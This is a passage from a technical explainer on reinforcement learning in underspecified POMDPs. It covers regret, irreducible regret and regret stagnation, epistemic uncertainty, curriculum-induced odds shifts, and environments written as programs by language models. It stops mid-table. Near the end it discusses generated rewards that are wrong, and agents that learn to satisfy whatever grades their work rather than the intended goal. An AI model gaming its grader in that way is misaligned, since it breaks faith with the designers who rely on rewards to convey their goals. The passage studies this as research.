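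Regret is measured against the best policy for each level, whereas a folded POMDP has one best policy overall. A designer who keeps track of θ can restore the per-level comparison by finding the best attainable value c(θ) in each level and subtracting it from the first reward there, without letting the agent see the change. A policy's value in that level is then V(π; θ) − c(θ), the negative of its regret. Maximizing the worst-case value of the altered family therefore minimizes worst-case regret, so the methods for multi-environment POMDPs apply here too. However, computing c(θ) requires solving every level separately beforehand, which is infeasible for the full cheese maze.

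Folding also assumes that Λ is fixed before anyone chooses an agent policy. An environment policy instead gives each agent policy its own folded POMDP. If a replay method changes its distribution as the mouse improves, training goes through a sequence of POMDPs. The designer can't learn which distribution should come next by solving any one of them.

Mediratta and colleagues compare an underspecified POMDP to a level editor. Folding θ into the state makes the cheese's position a random event, like a slip of the mouse's foot, and the tuple no longer shows that a designer could have chosen it. This matters if the designer wants to know what the mouse has learned. If the cheese is in the corner in 999 of 1,000 levels, a mouse that goes to the corner and an equally skilled mouse that goes to the cheese have values in the folded POMDP that differ by at most 0.001. To tell them apart, the designer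 has to take θ back out of the state and choose a level where the cheese is not in the corner.

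## What changes when the agent cannot see which level it is in?

A designer can always look up which level is running, but the agent may have to work it out as it acts. If the agent sees θ, it can treat each level as a separate problem. Otherwise, it must make its early moves before it knows which level it is in, and those moves may lose reward that it can't recover.

### One policy for every level

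Suppose the policy sees θ. Its value in a level then depends only on the part of the policy that applies to that level. We can therefore take the best policy for each level and combine them all into one, which looks at θ and follows the matching policy. This combined policy is optimal in every level at once, so its mean value equals the mean of the best values. No policy can have a higher mean, because no policy exceeds the best value in any level. This short proof, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues give for their fully observed mazes, shows that

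E[max V(π; θ)] = max E[V(π; θ)]

where E averages over levels from Λ and each maximum is over policies. It follows that a policy's mean regret is simply the distance between its mean value and the best mean.

In the earlier corridor, where the cheese is two steps to the left or right, a mouse that sees the cheese walks straight to it and scores 0.81 in both levels.

### Regret that no policy can avoid

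If θ is hidden, we can no longer combine the policies in this way. Before its first step, the mouse has the same history in both levels, so it can't go left in one and right in the other. With the cheese on the left 90% of the time, the mean of the two levels' best values is still 0.81, but the highest mean value a single policy can achieve is 0.782, which the mouse gets by going left first. The difference, about 0.028, is the *irreducible regret*, the smallest mean regret any policy can have.

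Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove an identity that covers the general case. Let Φ be the set of policies open to the agent, which here means policies that don't see θ, and let every maximum and minimum run over Φ. Then

G(π; Λ) = [max V(π′; Λ) − V(π; Λ)] + min G(π′; Λ)

The bracketed term is the value π loses by not being the best policy for Λ, and further training can remove it. The last term is the irreducible regret. To prove this, we write mean regret as the mean of the best values on each level minus V(π; Λ). Adding and subtracting the highest mean value any single policy achieves splits this into the bracketed term and the difference between the mean of the best values and that highest mean. This difference is the mean regret of the policy with the highest mean value, and no policy has lower mean regret.

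A mouse that goes right first has a mean regret of 0.251, of which 0.223 is avoidable. Going left first reduces the mean regret to the unavoidable 0.028.

Regret of this kind compares the agent with policies that have the same limited view. The best policy for the level with cheese on the left, for example, goes left without seeing the cheese. So the identity counts only the value the agent loses by not knowing which level it is in, and excludes any value it loses because it can't see part of the state within a level.

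The irreducible regret depends on the level distribution. In the corridor it is 0.279 times the probability of the less likely side, so it rises to 0.139 when both sides are equally likely and falls to zero when the cheese is always on one side. It can also be zero when the agent cannot tell which level it is in. *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026) shows that an unavoidable loss of this kind is zero exactly when some action is optimal in almost every state the agent might be in. If the cheese were always on the left, two steps away in one level and five in the other, the mouse would lose nothing by not knowing the distance.

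Sometimes an agent must take extra steps to find out which level it is in. Suppose the cheese is three steps away instead of two, and a sign on a side square next to the start shows which way to go. Reading the sign and stepping back takes two steps, so a mouse that reads it always scores 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.590. A mouse that guesses scores 0.729 if it is right and 0.387 if it is wrong. If both sides are equally likely, guessing averages 0.558, so reading the sign is better. If the cheese is on the left 90% of the time, going left averages 0.695, which is better than reading the sign. The mouse should read it only when the likelier side has a probability below about 59%. In both cases some irreducible regret remains, because a mouse that knew the level would neither guess wrong nor stop to read.

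### When regret-based training stops teaching

A designer that looks for high regret usually finds levels where the agent can improve. But high regret doesn't mean the agent can improve if that regret is irreducible, as Beukman and colleagues show with the two T-mazes described earlier. The agent can't tell the mazes apart, so the most it can guarantee in both is an expected reward of 0, which is a regret of 1.

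Suppose there are also ordinary mazes, where reaching the goal gives 0.9 and failing gives 0. An agent that fails all of them has a regret of at most 0.9 there, so its worst-case regret is still 1, the same as for an agent that solves them all. Both agents are optimal under minimax regret. A designer that maximizes regret will offer each of the two T-mazes half the time and never an ordinary maze, even though the ordinary mazes are the only ones where the agent can still learn something. Beukman and colleagues call this *regret stagnation*.

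Beukman and colleagues' remedy is to play the regret game in rounds. The first round is the usual game, which here ends with the designer choosing only T-mazes. The agent must then keep its current behavior after any history that could arise in those levels. In the next round, the designer chooses from the remaining levels, and the agent may change what it does after any other history. An ordinary maze looks different from a T-maze, so the agent is free to learn it. The rounds continue until they have covered every level. Beukman and colleagues prove that each round leaves regret unchanged in the levels from earlier rounds and never raises the worst-case regret over the rest.

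The result isn't always the best policy for those remaining levels. If one of them begins with the same observations as a T-maze, the agent has to act as it would in the T-maze until the two histories differ. A designer who cared more about that level than about the T-mazes might prefer a different policy.

The practical version, ReMiDi, keeps several buffers of levels. It fills one by ordinary regret-based replay for a set number of steps, then starts another and rejects any level whose whole history could have occurred in an earlier buffer. It trains a single policy, updating it only on the parts of an episode that distinguish the level from those in earlier buffers.

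In one experiment, an agent faces 64 levers, one of which is correct. The designer can reveal the correct lever or hide it, and hiding it multiplies the reward or penalty by 10. An agent that guesses at random when the lever is hidden expects a reward of about −9.7. The best possible reward is 10, so its regret is about 19.7. When the lever is visible, regret can't exceed 2. Regret-based replay therefore trained almost entirely on hidden levers. Its agent and ReMiDi's both found the hidden lever about once in 64 tries, the best rate that guessing allows. When the correct lever was visible, ReMiDi's agent always chose it, while the other agent did little better than chance.

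Beukman and colleagues also trained four simulated robots on a mixture of walking tasks and tasks that required an arbitrary action the robot could not know. They compared ReMiDi with replay of high-regret levels and replay of low-reward levels, then tested the robots only on walking. The table gives average rewards over ten runs.

| Robot | High-regret replay | Low-reward replay | ReMiDi |
|---|---|---|---|
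| Ant | −50 | −49 | 257 |
| Cheetah | −19 | −16 | 321 |
| Hopper | 67 | 86 | 193 |
| Walker | 126 | 148 | 344 |

In a maze experiment, the designer could blank out everything the agent saw. Regret-based replay again chose these blanked-out levels almost every time, and its agent did worse than ReMiDi's on normal mazes. It still solved many of them, so training on levels with irreducible regret isn't always useless.

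These results show that stagnation can be severe, but they give little evidence of how often it happens. Beukman and colleagues built the tasks to have high irreducible regret and gave the regret-based methods exact regret scores. They note that stagnation hasn't been a major problem in earlier benchmarks, partly because one policy can often do well on all the levels, and partly because the usual estimates of regret are poor. Better estimates could make the problem worse. ReMiDi also needs to know which histories are possible in which levels. The researchers could calculate this exactly for these tasks, but often couldn't for others. Work on environment design still commonly uses the one-round game, as in Mead and colleagues' 2026 method. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest a refinement like Beukman and colleagues' for cases where irreducible regret weakens their own bound on goal misgeneralization.

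### An agent can see the level and still not understand it

So far the agent has lacked information about θ. In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) point out that an agent can have all the information and still not know how to read it. They imagine a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can look through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time, or follow a hand-drawn map, which always shows the right enclosure. In the training zoos, the robot can learn to read every map perfectly, so following the map is the best policy. In new zoos it may misread the map, and if it does so more than 5% of the time, looking through the windows is the better policy.

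The map shows θ completely, so the task is fully observed. But training on a limited number of zoos leaves open many ways of reading a new map, so the robot is uncertain where the otters are, much as if the map didn't show them.

Ghosh and colleagues turn this into a POMDP. Let D be everything the agent could learn from its training levels, and let M be one complete hypothesis about how the environment behaves, including in levels the agent has never seen. Given a prior over hypotheses, D determines a posterior P(M | D). In the *epistemic POMDP*, each episode begins by drawing M from this posterior. The state is the pair (M, s), where M stays fixed during the episode and the agent sees only s. This is the earlier folding construction, except that the hidden part is a hypothesis about all the levels rather than a single level. If the prior is right, a policy's value in the epistemic POMDP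 equals its expected value at test time, by the same averaging argument.

Ghosh and colleagues trained an agent with a standard learning algorithm on 10,000 pictures of clothing. The agent sees a picture and guesses the type of clothing from ten labels until it is right or has made 20 guesses, with a penalty of 1 for each wrong guess. Because the right label for a training picture never changes, the best policy in training always gives the same answer to the same picture. When the agent's first guess on a new picture was wrong, it kept repeating that guess, for a total penalty of 20. An agent that tries labels in order of likelihood and never repeats one receives a penalty of at most 9. This second agent did much better on new pictures, although both had performed equally well in training.

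If the agent has no memory, it should choose at random, with probabilities proportional to the square roots of its beliefs. Suppose there are only two possible labels, and the agent assigns them probabilities of 90% and 10%. It should guess the first three quarters of the time and the second one quarter of the time, which leads to an average of 0.6 wrong guesses if the number of guesses is unlimited. Guessing in proportion to the beliefs themselves leads to an average of 1.0. With memory, the average is only 0.1, because the agent switches labels after one mistake.

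A policy can be optimal under most hypotheses and still do badly on average. Suppose an action gives a reward of 1 per step under a hypothesis with 99% probability and −200 under the alternative. Always taking it is optimal in 99% of cases, but its mean reward is −1.01 per step. Choosing at random between this action and doing nothing halves the loss, and doing nothing avoids it. General-purpose randomness is also unreliable, because the agent should often be random only where it is unsure. In one example, the agent should toss a coin at the top of a branching path and then follow its choice all the way down. Random choices further down make it miss both possible goals.

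Memory can also hurt performance on new levels if the agent's beliefs cover only the training levels. *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues, 2023) trained an agent with memory on 128 mazes whose walls and goal it could not see. The agent learned to identify θ only among those 128 values. It could find out which maze it was in by bumping into walls, and then follow the route it had memorized. It succeeded in 85% of episodes in the training mazes but did about as well as random movement in new ones.

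### The Procgen experiment

Exact planning in an epistemic POMDP is infeasible for most games, so Ghosh and colleagues approximate it with a method called LEEP. They draw four random samples of the training levels, which stand in for four hypotheses from the posterior, and train a policy on each. LEEP combines the policies by giving each action the highest probability that any of the four assigns to it, then rescaling the probabilities to sum to one. An action that only one policy supports therefore gets more weight than it would from averaging. If three policies would certainly go left and one would certainly go right, the combined policy goes each way half the time, whereas an average would go left 75% of the time. A penalty discourages each policy from differing from the combined policy.

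They tested LEEP on four Procgen games in which earlier agents had done much worse on new levels than on training levels: Maze, Heist, BigFish and Dodgeball. The agents saw the screen as a 64-by-64 color image, chose among 15 actions, and trained on 200 levels before playing levels from the game's full distribution. They compared LEEP with PPO, a standard training algorithm, and averaged the results over five runs. LEEP scored higher on new levels in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and about the same in BigFish. In another test, with only 50 training mazes, PPO's score on new mazes fell during training until it was worse than that of the untrained, random policy, but LEEP's did not.

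Ghosh and colleagues present these results as learning curves. Zisselman and colleagues later reported that their method, ExpGen, clearly improves on LEEP. After training on 200 levels, ExpGen solved 74% of new levels in Heist and 83% in Maze, where the best earlier method solved 66%.

ExpGen also trains several reward-seeking policies. The agent does what they recommend when they agree, and otherwise switches to a separate policy that learned to visit as much of the level as possible. Exploring carried over to new mazes far better than reward-seeking. After training on 200 mazes, the exploration score was 1.7% lower on new mazes, while the reward of an ordinary agent was 38.8% lower. An agent can memorize the way to the cheese in each training maze, but a policy that covers a whole maze is harder to memorize.

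It is less clear how much of LEEP's gain comes from modeling uncertainty. Training several policies without the penalty also beat PPO, though by less than LEEP did, so some of the gain came from having more policies. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that four samples are a crude substitute for a posterior. LEEP's combined policy also has no memory, so it can hedge between hypotheses but can't rule one out during an episode. ExpGen's larger gain fits the theory better, since an uncertain agent should often gather information.

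In *Beyond Markovian*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) apply the same framework to language models that solve math problems. They ask when a model benefits from going back and trying another approach. If four answers are equally likely and the agent learns whether each attempt is right, an agent that always gives the same answer succeeds a quarter of the time, while one that eliminates wrong answers always succeeds eventually. Their training method, BARL, treats a set of candidate answers as hypotheses and lowers the weight of those that don't fit the rewards so far. BARL models solved more problems than models trained with standard methods, using up to 50% fewer tokens (units of text) than one of them. However, a model working on a new problem gets no reward and has to judge from its own reasoning whether an attempt is right, so the fourfold advantage in the example doesn't apply directly.

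### Training with the wrong odds

An agent that infers θ uses the training distribution of θ as its prior. If that distribution differs in deployment, the agent's belief about θ can be wrong even if it interprets every observation correctly.

Suppose the mouse with the sign trains with the cheese on each side equally often, but in deployment the cheese is on the left 90% of the time. The mouse learns to read the sign every time and scores 0.590. A mouse trained with the deployment odds would go left and average 0.695. A smaller shift, say to 70% on the left, would do no harm, because going left would still be the better plan.

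Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, call this problem *curriculum-induced covariate shift*. Any designer that favors useful levels changes how often each setting comes up. Provided that training includes every level the agent will meet, this affects which action is best only if the agent's history leaves something relevant about θ uncertain when it has to act. Their example is a self-driving car that trains mostly on roads with hard-to-see ice and then drives too slowly in fair weather.

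The simplest remedy, *naive grounding*, draws the hidden facts from their true distribution and lets the designer control everything else. Jiang and colleagues tested this in a game where an agent passes through up to eight rooms, kicking open locked doors, then eats an apple or a banana. Only one fruit is correct, and the agent can't tell which. The apple is correct 70% of the time. Choosing correctly earns 3 for the apple and 10 for the banana. Always choosing the apple therefore earns 2.1 on average and always choosing the banana earns 3.0, so the agent should choose the banana unless the apple is correct more than about 77% of the time.

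A regret-maximizing designer kept changing which fruit was correct more often, and its agent did worst. Random levels used the true odds but didn't start with the easier layouts, and the agent's average reward leveled off around 1.0. With naive grounding, the fruit kept its true odds, but the designer could still adjust the number of rooms. That agent learned to choose the banana and solved levels with more rooms.

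Naive grounding has a disadvantage when the hidden facts affect the whole episode. If ice is rare, the agent seldom practices on it. Jiang and colleagues' main method, SAMPLR, lets the designer choose icy roads but corrects what the agent learns from them. At each step:

1. The agent observes what happens on the chosen road and picks an action.
2. The method works out how likely each hidden setting is, given the agent's history and the *true* odds.
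3. It draws a hidden setting from that distribution and puts a second simulator into a matching state.
4. It carries out the agent's action there, and the agent learns from the resulting reward and next state.

The agent therefore practices in situations that icy roads produce, such as sliding toward the edge of the track, but it learns what to expect next from the true odds.

They tried this in a racing simulator where some track tiles had invisible ice with no grip. The share of icy tiles varied by track and averaged about 6%. After training, the agents drove on longer tracks modeled on Formula 1 circuits. The table gives average scores over ten runs.

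| Icy tiles in the test | Random levels | Regret-based replay | Naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

SAMPLR matched naive grounding on the true distribution and did clearly better when 40% or more of the tiles were icy. Ordinary regret-based replay came last in every row because it trained the agent on less ice than random sampling did, not because it made the agent too cautious. Scores can be much higher on a dry track, so mistakes there tend to produce more regret. So it is hard to predict which way a curriculum will distort the odds just from knowing that it favors high regret.

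The correction depends on strong assumptions. Someone must know the true distribution of the hidden facts, the simulator must be able to restart from any state, and the method needs an accurate way to infer hidden settings from the agent's history. In the racing test, the second simulator was a perfect copy of the first. Training must also include every setting that can occur in deployment. Beukman and colleagues object that a regret-maximizing designer may violate this condition by choosing only levels with irreducible regret. Correcting the odds within those levels wouldn't help the agent learn the ordinary mazes it never sees.

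Later work has focused more on the shift itself than on this correction. Jiang's thesis, *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023), presents the shift as a basic problem for curricula in reinforcement learning. Changing the level distribution also means that the agent's learning problem keeps changing while it trains. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) studies this effect and whether techniques that make training more stable also help the agent keep adapting. This difficulty can arise even when the agent sees θ, so revealing the level would remove the bias in its beliefs but not necessarily the instability.

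## Can programs written by language models serve as free parameters?

The definition of an underspecified POMDP doesn't restrict what Θ contains. A setting θ can be a number, a grid of walls, or the text of a program that implements a whole environment. Running that program produces one level. The level generator consists of the language model, its prompt, the archive of earlier programs the model reads, and the filters that reject some of its output. Changing the prompt changes the level distribution Λ but not Θ.

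Programs written by a language model can serve as free parameters, but Θ is then infinite, so several theorems about finite Θ need extra assumptions to carry over. Also, no algorithm can determine for every level whether any policy can solve it.

### From filling in settings to writing programs

In some early systems, the language model chose settings for an environment that people had already written. *EnvGen* (Zala, Cho et al., 2024) gave GPT-4 a blank template for the survival game Crafter. GPT-4 filled in settings such as the terrain, the agent's starting items and the chance of finding certain objects. A small agent trained partly in these environments and partly in the original game. GPT-4 then received the agent's success rate on each task and filled in the template again. The whole training process used only four calls to GPT-4. These agents scored 32.2% on a measure that combines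 22 achievements, compared with 26.4% for agents that spent the same number of extra steps in the original game.

EnvGen's template fixes Θ in advance, so the model only selects which parts of it to use. AgentGen, another 2024 system, generated the environments themselves. *AutoGym* (Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin, 2026) describes them as planning environments of graded difficulty.

When a language model writes the program, nobody has to foresee what might vary. A template for the cheese maze could list the positions of the walls and the cheese. A program could also add a river that floods every ten steps, even if the template has no setting for rivers.

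### How OMNI-EPIC invents tasks

Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, let a language model invent tasks for a simulated robot and write an environment for each one. The system starts with an archive of three task descriptions and repeats these steps:

1. The model reads a few similar tasks from the archive, including ones that agents failed, and describes a new task in English.
2. The model turns the description into Python code. One function sets up the scene, another advances the simulation, a third computes the reward and a fourth ends the episode. A separate function checks for success.
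3. If the code doesn't compile, the model sees the error and tries again, up to five times. After that the system drops the task.
4. The model compares the task with similar ones in the archive, and the system discards it if the model finds it uninteresting.
5. An agent trains on the task, starting from the policy for the most similar task already solved.
6. If the success check passes, the task enters the archive as solved. If not, the model can revise the environment a limited number of times before the task enters the archive as failed.

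For a task such as crossing a bridge with moving segments, the program builds the bridge, moves the segments, rewards progress and ends the episode if the robot falls.

Faldor and colleagues did five short runs with training. In the run they describe in detail, agents learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the system discarded one as uninteresting. Some new tasks clearly built on old ones. After agents had crossed a bridge with gaps and a bridge with moving segments, the system combined the two, and an agent learned the combination. After an agent failed to push a box to a target on a moving platform, later platform tasks did not involve pushing.

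The archive and the judgments of interest also made the tasks more varied, as measured in longer runs that skipped training and assumed that agents would solve every task. A second measure counted new tasks that agents solved and that a language model rated as interesting. OMNI-EPIC scored higher on this too, but the comparison with a version without the interest filter is biased in its favor, because the filter already selects for interesting tasks.

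Each task gets its own agent, so these experiments don't test whether one policy can handle many generated levels.

### Evolving mazes and policies together

In COvolve, Sygkounas and colleagues use a language model, GPT-5.2 in the main experiments, to write both the levels and the policies. In each round, the model writes several variations on an existing policy, and the system keeps the one that does best on the newest level. The system then runs every stored policy on every stored level for 100 episodes and records the success rates. From these, a linear program finds the mixture of policies with the highest success rate on its worst level. The agent draws one policy from this mixture at the start of each episode. Finally, the model writes several variations on the newest level, and the system keeps the one on which the mixture does worst.

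The designer here chooses the worst of a few candidates, whereas in the formal game it would choose the worst level in all of Θ. If the candidates were five independent draws, they would include at least one level from the hardest tenth of the generator's output only about 41% of the time.

Sygkounas and colleagues restrict the designer to keep it from walling off the goal. In their grid mazes, a search algorithm that accounts for keys and locked doors must find a route to the goal, and the program has up to 1,000 attempts to produce a layout that passes. In a second setting, where a disk moves among rectangular obstacles, the program can't alter the test for reaching the goal. In a driving simulator, the prompt forbids unavoidable collisions and allows only one structural change at a time.

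They tested the results on four environments that had played no part in the evolution.

| Test | Latest policy | Equal mixture of all policies | Optimized mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-room maze | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Maze with one key and door | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Maze with a locked room | 1.00 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Driving in an unfamiliar town | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.71 |

The three mazes were much easier than the evolved levels. The best maze policy was a program that searched for a route at every step, so its success on new mazes isn't surprising. The driving result gives some evidence for the optimized mixture, but it comes from only two runs. The gradual increase in difficulty clearly mattered, because the model failed when asked to write a policy directly for the hardest level in each setting.

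The prompt tells the model to write maze programs that produce a new layout in every episode, so one level, or value of θ, covers many mazes rather than one. The success rate for a program is an average over its mazes, so a guarantee for each program can hold even if the policy always fails in some of them.

### What newer systems generate

*SimWorld Studio* (2026) describes a language model that builds three-dimensional worlds in Unreal Engine 5, a game engine. After changes to the scene, the system checks for collisions and unsupported objects, and a second model compares screenshots with the request. When one generated maze had no clear path, the first model removed some obstacles and wrote a reusable procedure for clearing blocked mazes. Later builds can use that procedure, so the system improves without any change to the model's weights. In a test on nine scenes, specialized tools raised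 the average quality score from 0.16 to 0.45, the checks added 0.10, and the growing library of procedures added 0.21.

The system creates a navigation task by picking a start and a goal that are connected on the engine's map of walkable ground. The agents in the experiments were language models that learned by storing lessons and rules. Spreading 200 training episodes across 30 environments instead of one raised the largest model's test success rate by 5.5 percentage points. In another experiment, agents succeeded on an outside test 90% of the time when the training difficulty rose as they improved, 72% when it stayed fixed and 50% without training. But difficulty had only eight levels, which combined path length and obstacle density. The 18-point gain over fixed difficulty is evidence for adjusting difficulty, which doesn't require the freedom to write arbitrary programs.

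By 2026, researchers had built many such systems for language-model agents that use websites, software tools and command lines. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) divides the systems that generate code into three groups, by whether they start from existing tasks, from real systems such as websites, or from almost nothing. The paper defines an environment as an ordinary POMDP, so its formal model does not represent what varies between environments.

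*Know What You Don't Know* (2026) comes closer to the underspecified POMDP. It distinguishes the properties a generator can deliberately vary from how the generator divides its effort among them, which is similar to the distinction between Θ and Λ. The generator can change both in response to the agent's performance. We could model this by letting Θ contain all programs from the start and treating newly available properties as a change in which programs Λ can produce.

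Generators also differ in whether the levels they produce depend on the agent. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) measures how often the agent passes an existing task, then chooses how to alter the task so that its difficulty suits the agent. This is close to an environment policy. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) selects coding environments without running an agent, using validity checks and measures of the code that take little compute.

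Other systems have a language model simulate the environment's responses instead of writing a program. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) warns that in long episodes these simulations can drift away from anything a real environment could do. In such a system θ would be a prompt, and the level would also depend on the simulating model. Programs have a milder form of this dependence, since the same Python file can behave differently with another version of a physics simulator. For θ to determine a level, the designer has to fix everything else the level depends on.

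### When programs have different inputs and outputs

In *DeLF*, Afshar and Li (2024) asked GPT-4 to design the observations and actions for an environment before writing its code. One environment was a recommender system, which suggests products and observes what the user buys. Another was a swimmer, which moves by applying torque at its joints. Their observations and actions differ, so a policy for one couldn't run in the other.

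We can still fit both into one underspecified POMDP if its sets of states, observations and actions include those of every program. A program can ignore actions that it doesn't recognize. But this makes the task harder, because the agent now has to learn which actions work.

Most systems avoid the difficulty by using a shared interface. OMNI-EPIC's experiments all use the same robot with six actions. COvolve lets the observation format vary, but gives the language model the new format when asking it to write the next policy. Language-model agents can use text for both observations and actions, so one policy can act in any program that reads and writes text.

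If messages can be any length, however, a level may not have a best policy. Suppose a program takes a positive whole number n from the agent, gives a reward of 1 − 1/n and ends the episode. Whatever number the agent chooses, a larger one would give a higher reward. We can still define regret by replacing the best value with the supremum, the smallest number that no policy's value exceeds, which is 1 here. Alternatively, we can limit the length of messages, so that the agent has a best answer.

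### What changes when Θ is infinite

There is no uniform distribution over all programs, because the probabilities would sum to infinity if every program had the same positive probability and to zero if each had probability zero. Limiting the length makes a uniform distribution possible but useless. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ texts of 1,000 tokens, and nearly all of them are gibberish. So uniform domain randomization has no useful counterpart for programs, and a "random program" always means one drawn from a particular generator.

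There may also be no worst level. Suppose program n puts the cheese one step to the left of the mouse and n squares of open corridor to the right, with no step limit. A mouse that always explores the right end first reaches the cheese on move 2n + 1, so its value is γ²ⁿ, while the best possible value is 1. With γ = 0.99, the mouse's regret is about 0.18 when n = 10 and 0.87 when n = 100. As n grows, the regret approaches 1 without reaching it, so the designer can always make the level worse by adding another square. The 128-step limit of the cheese maze would prevent this, because once n reached 64 the mouse would score 0 and its regret would be 1.

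A policy with the lowest worst-case regret exists under fairly mild conditions, even if no level is the worst. Suppose all programs share a finite set of actions and a countable set of observations, rewards are bounded and γ is below 1. A policy is then a list of action probabilities for each possible history. Take a sequence of policies whose worst-case regrets approach the greatest lower bound over all policies. In some subsequence, every probability converges. The limits define a policy, and in each level the values of the policies in the subsequence converge to its value. Its regret in any level therefore can't exceed that bound.

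The table shows what happens to some other results under the same conditions.

| Result for finite Θ | With infinitely many programs |
|---|---|
| Folding a fixed Λ into an ordinary POMDP preserves values | Still true, with the program as part of the hidden state |
| Mean regret is the avoidable loss plus the irreducible regret | Still true |
| The best guaranteed value equals the best value under the worst Λ | Still true if we use the infimum over Λ, but a worst Λ may not exist |
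| With n levels, a mixture of n deterministic policies is enough for the best guarantee | Gives no finite limit |
| Environment policies can produce nearly any ranking of policies | The proof needs changes, because a policy may have no highest or lowest value |
| Playing the regret game in rounds eventually covers every level | The rounds may never end |

All the finite results apply to a finite archive. For example, COvolve's linear program gives the best mixture of its stored policies for its stored levels, to the extent that the measured success rates are accurate. This guarantee doesn't extend to the next program the language model writes.

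### Can anyone check that a level is solvable?

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Similarly, no algorithm can decide, for every generated level, whether it is solvable. For any program P, we can build a maze in which a locked door separates the mouse from the cheese. The maze runs one more instruction of P at each time step, and the door opens if P stops. The mouse can reach the cheese if and only if P stops, so an algorithm that could recognize every solvable maze would also solve Turing's problem.

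Each step of this maze finishes quickly, so a time limit on individual steps would not detect the problem. Limiting episode length makes solvability decidable, but a brute-force check of a 128-step episode could require trying 4¹²⁸ (about 10⁷⁷) sequences of moves.

Estimating the best attainable value is more feasible in principle. If every step finishes, an algorithm could approximate this value, and therefore the regret, to any accuracy we like, because discounting lets us ignore rewards far in the future. With γ = 0.99, cheese that the mouse reaches after 1,000 steps is worth less than 0.00005. For most programs, the approximation would still take too much computation. Sygkounas and colleagues suggest minimax regret as a future objective for COvolve, which would require a way to estimate regret with less computation.

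Verifying a solution is much easier than proving that none exists. Noronha and colleagues' AutoGym uses this by planning a solution before it creates the environment. In one example, the agent must find out whether certain metal suppliers deliver on time. AutoGym first specifies which records and company policy the agent will need, then generates the database and adds misleading entries. It computes the answer from the finished database, where 78 of 96 deliveries (81.25%) were on time, below the required 90%. After checks and repairs, the two main experiments kept 297 and 280 tasks, each from 350 candidates.

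In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) examined 500 simulated websites that a language model had written for training web agents. Before repair, the sites had an average of 12.4 defects each, such as broken links and contradictory records, and only 48.6% of the tasks had a solution within the limits of the researchers' check. Simple rules for catching broken links and invalid data raised this to 53.2%, while a full process of checking and repair raised it to 94.8%.

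The defects also affected learning. Agents trained with the full process succeeded 58.7% of the time on unfamiliar generated websites, compared with only 38.5% when training skipped the check that tasks are feasible.

These checks in effect restrict Θ to the programs whose solutions the checker can find. Filtering by an agent's success has a similar effect. The tasks that OMNI-EPIC's archive labels as failures may include both impossible tasks and tasks that needed more training.

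### Different programs can define the same level

Renaming a variable changes a program's text but not its behavior. If θ is the text, the original and the renamed program are two members of Θ that define the same level. Duplicates don't affect the worst case or worst-case regret, but they affect the mean, because a maze that a generator writes in a hundred slightly different ways can receive much more weight than one it writes only once.

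No algorithm can find all such duplicates. If P runs forever, and only then, the maze whose door opens if P stops behaves identically to one whose door never opens. An algorithm that could recognize all equivalent levels would therefore again solve Turing's problem.

Systems designed to generate varied levels often compare the levels' text. To measure variety, Faldor and colleagues use a language model to convert each task's description and code into a list of numbers, project these lists onto a plane, and count how many cells of a grid the tasks occupy. According to Li and colleagues, the system Agent World Model also uses such lists to remove near-duplicates. Comparing text can overstate or understate how much levels differ. Two programs with different scenery may require the same behavior, while changing one coordinate can close the only route to the goal. Running the same policies in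 both programs would reveal some of these differences, though a finite test can't prove that two programs are equivalent.

### When the model also writes the reward

Each OMNI-EPIC program defines its own reward, so the goal varies with θ. Some definitions of an underspecified POMDP allow this. But then the formal model doesn't specify the true goal, because the reward in each level is whatever the program computes.

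Selecting levels by regret can favor programs with wrong rewards. Suppose the designer asks for ten programs that reward the mouse for reaching the cheese. Nine do, but the tenth mistakenly rewards it for reaching the top-left corner. The tenth program is still a valid level. A mouse that seeks the cheese in all ten does what the designer wanted, but it has high regret in the tenth under the rewards as written. A designer that searches for high regret will choose that level repeatedly, and training will push the mouse toward the corner in that level.

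We need something outside the program to compare the tenth reward with before we can call it wrong. We could include the English description of the task in θ, but someone would still have to decide which outcomes satisfy it. OMNI-EPIC's separate success check helps, since the agent doesn't train on it directly. However, the same model writes the check and the reward from the same description, so it can make the same mistake in both. In a study, 50 participants' judgments agreed with the success check 72.7% of the time. The check also determines which tasks enter the archive as solved, so its errors can affect later levels.

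COvolve avoids most of this because the goal stays the same. Its mazes can change in many ways, but the agent always has to reach the goal square. In the setting with the moving disk, the program doesn't control the test for success.

Generated rewards can work well when there is an independent measure of success. According to *Weights or Skills?* (2026), rewards generated by a system called Eureka outperformed those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks. Eureka's language model writes reward code for an existing simulator and revises it based on training results. Comparing its rewards with the experts' requires a score that is independent of both. Researchers can supply such a score for 29 fixed tasks, but a system that keeps inventing tasks needs a new score for each one. Even a correct reward doesn't settle what goal an agent learns from it, and the agent may merely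 learn to satisfy whatever grades its work.

### What "any computable environment" means in practice

Faldor and colleagues point out that Python can express any computation, so OMNI-EPIC "could potentially create any computable environment." This describes what Θ could contain, but programs can only approximate most values of a parameter such as friction, because there are uncountably many values and only countably many programs. Faldor and colleagues also acknowledge that the system they tested was much more limited, because it could only write environments for one physics simulator.

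Which levels appear depends on the generator and its filters. Noronha and colleagues provide some evidence of how much generators differ. To compare the difficulty of tasks from three sources, they had Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, attempt each task eight times. They counted a task as easy if the average score was at least 0.8 and as hard if it was below 0.3.

| Source of tasks | Easy | Medium | Hard |
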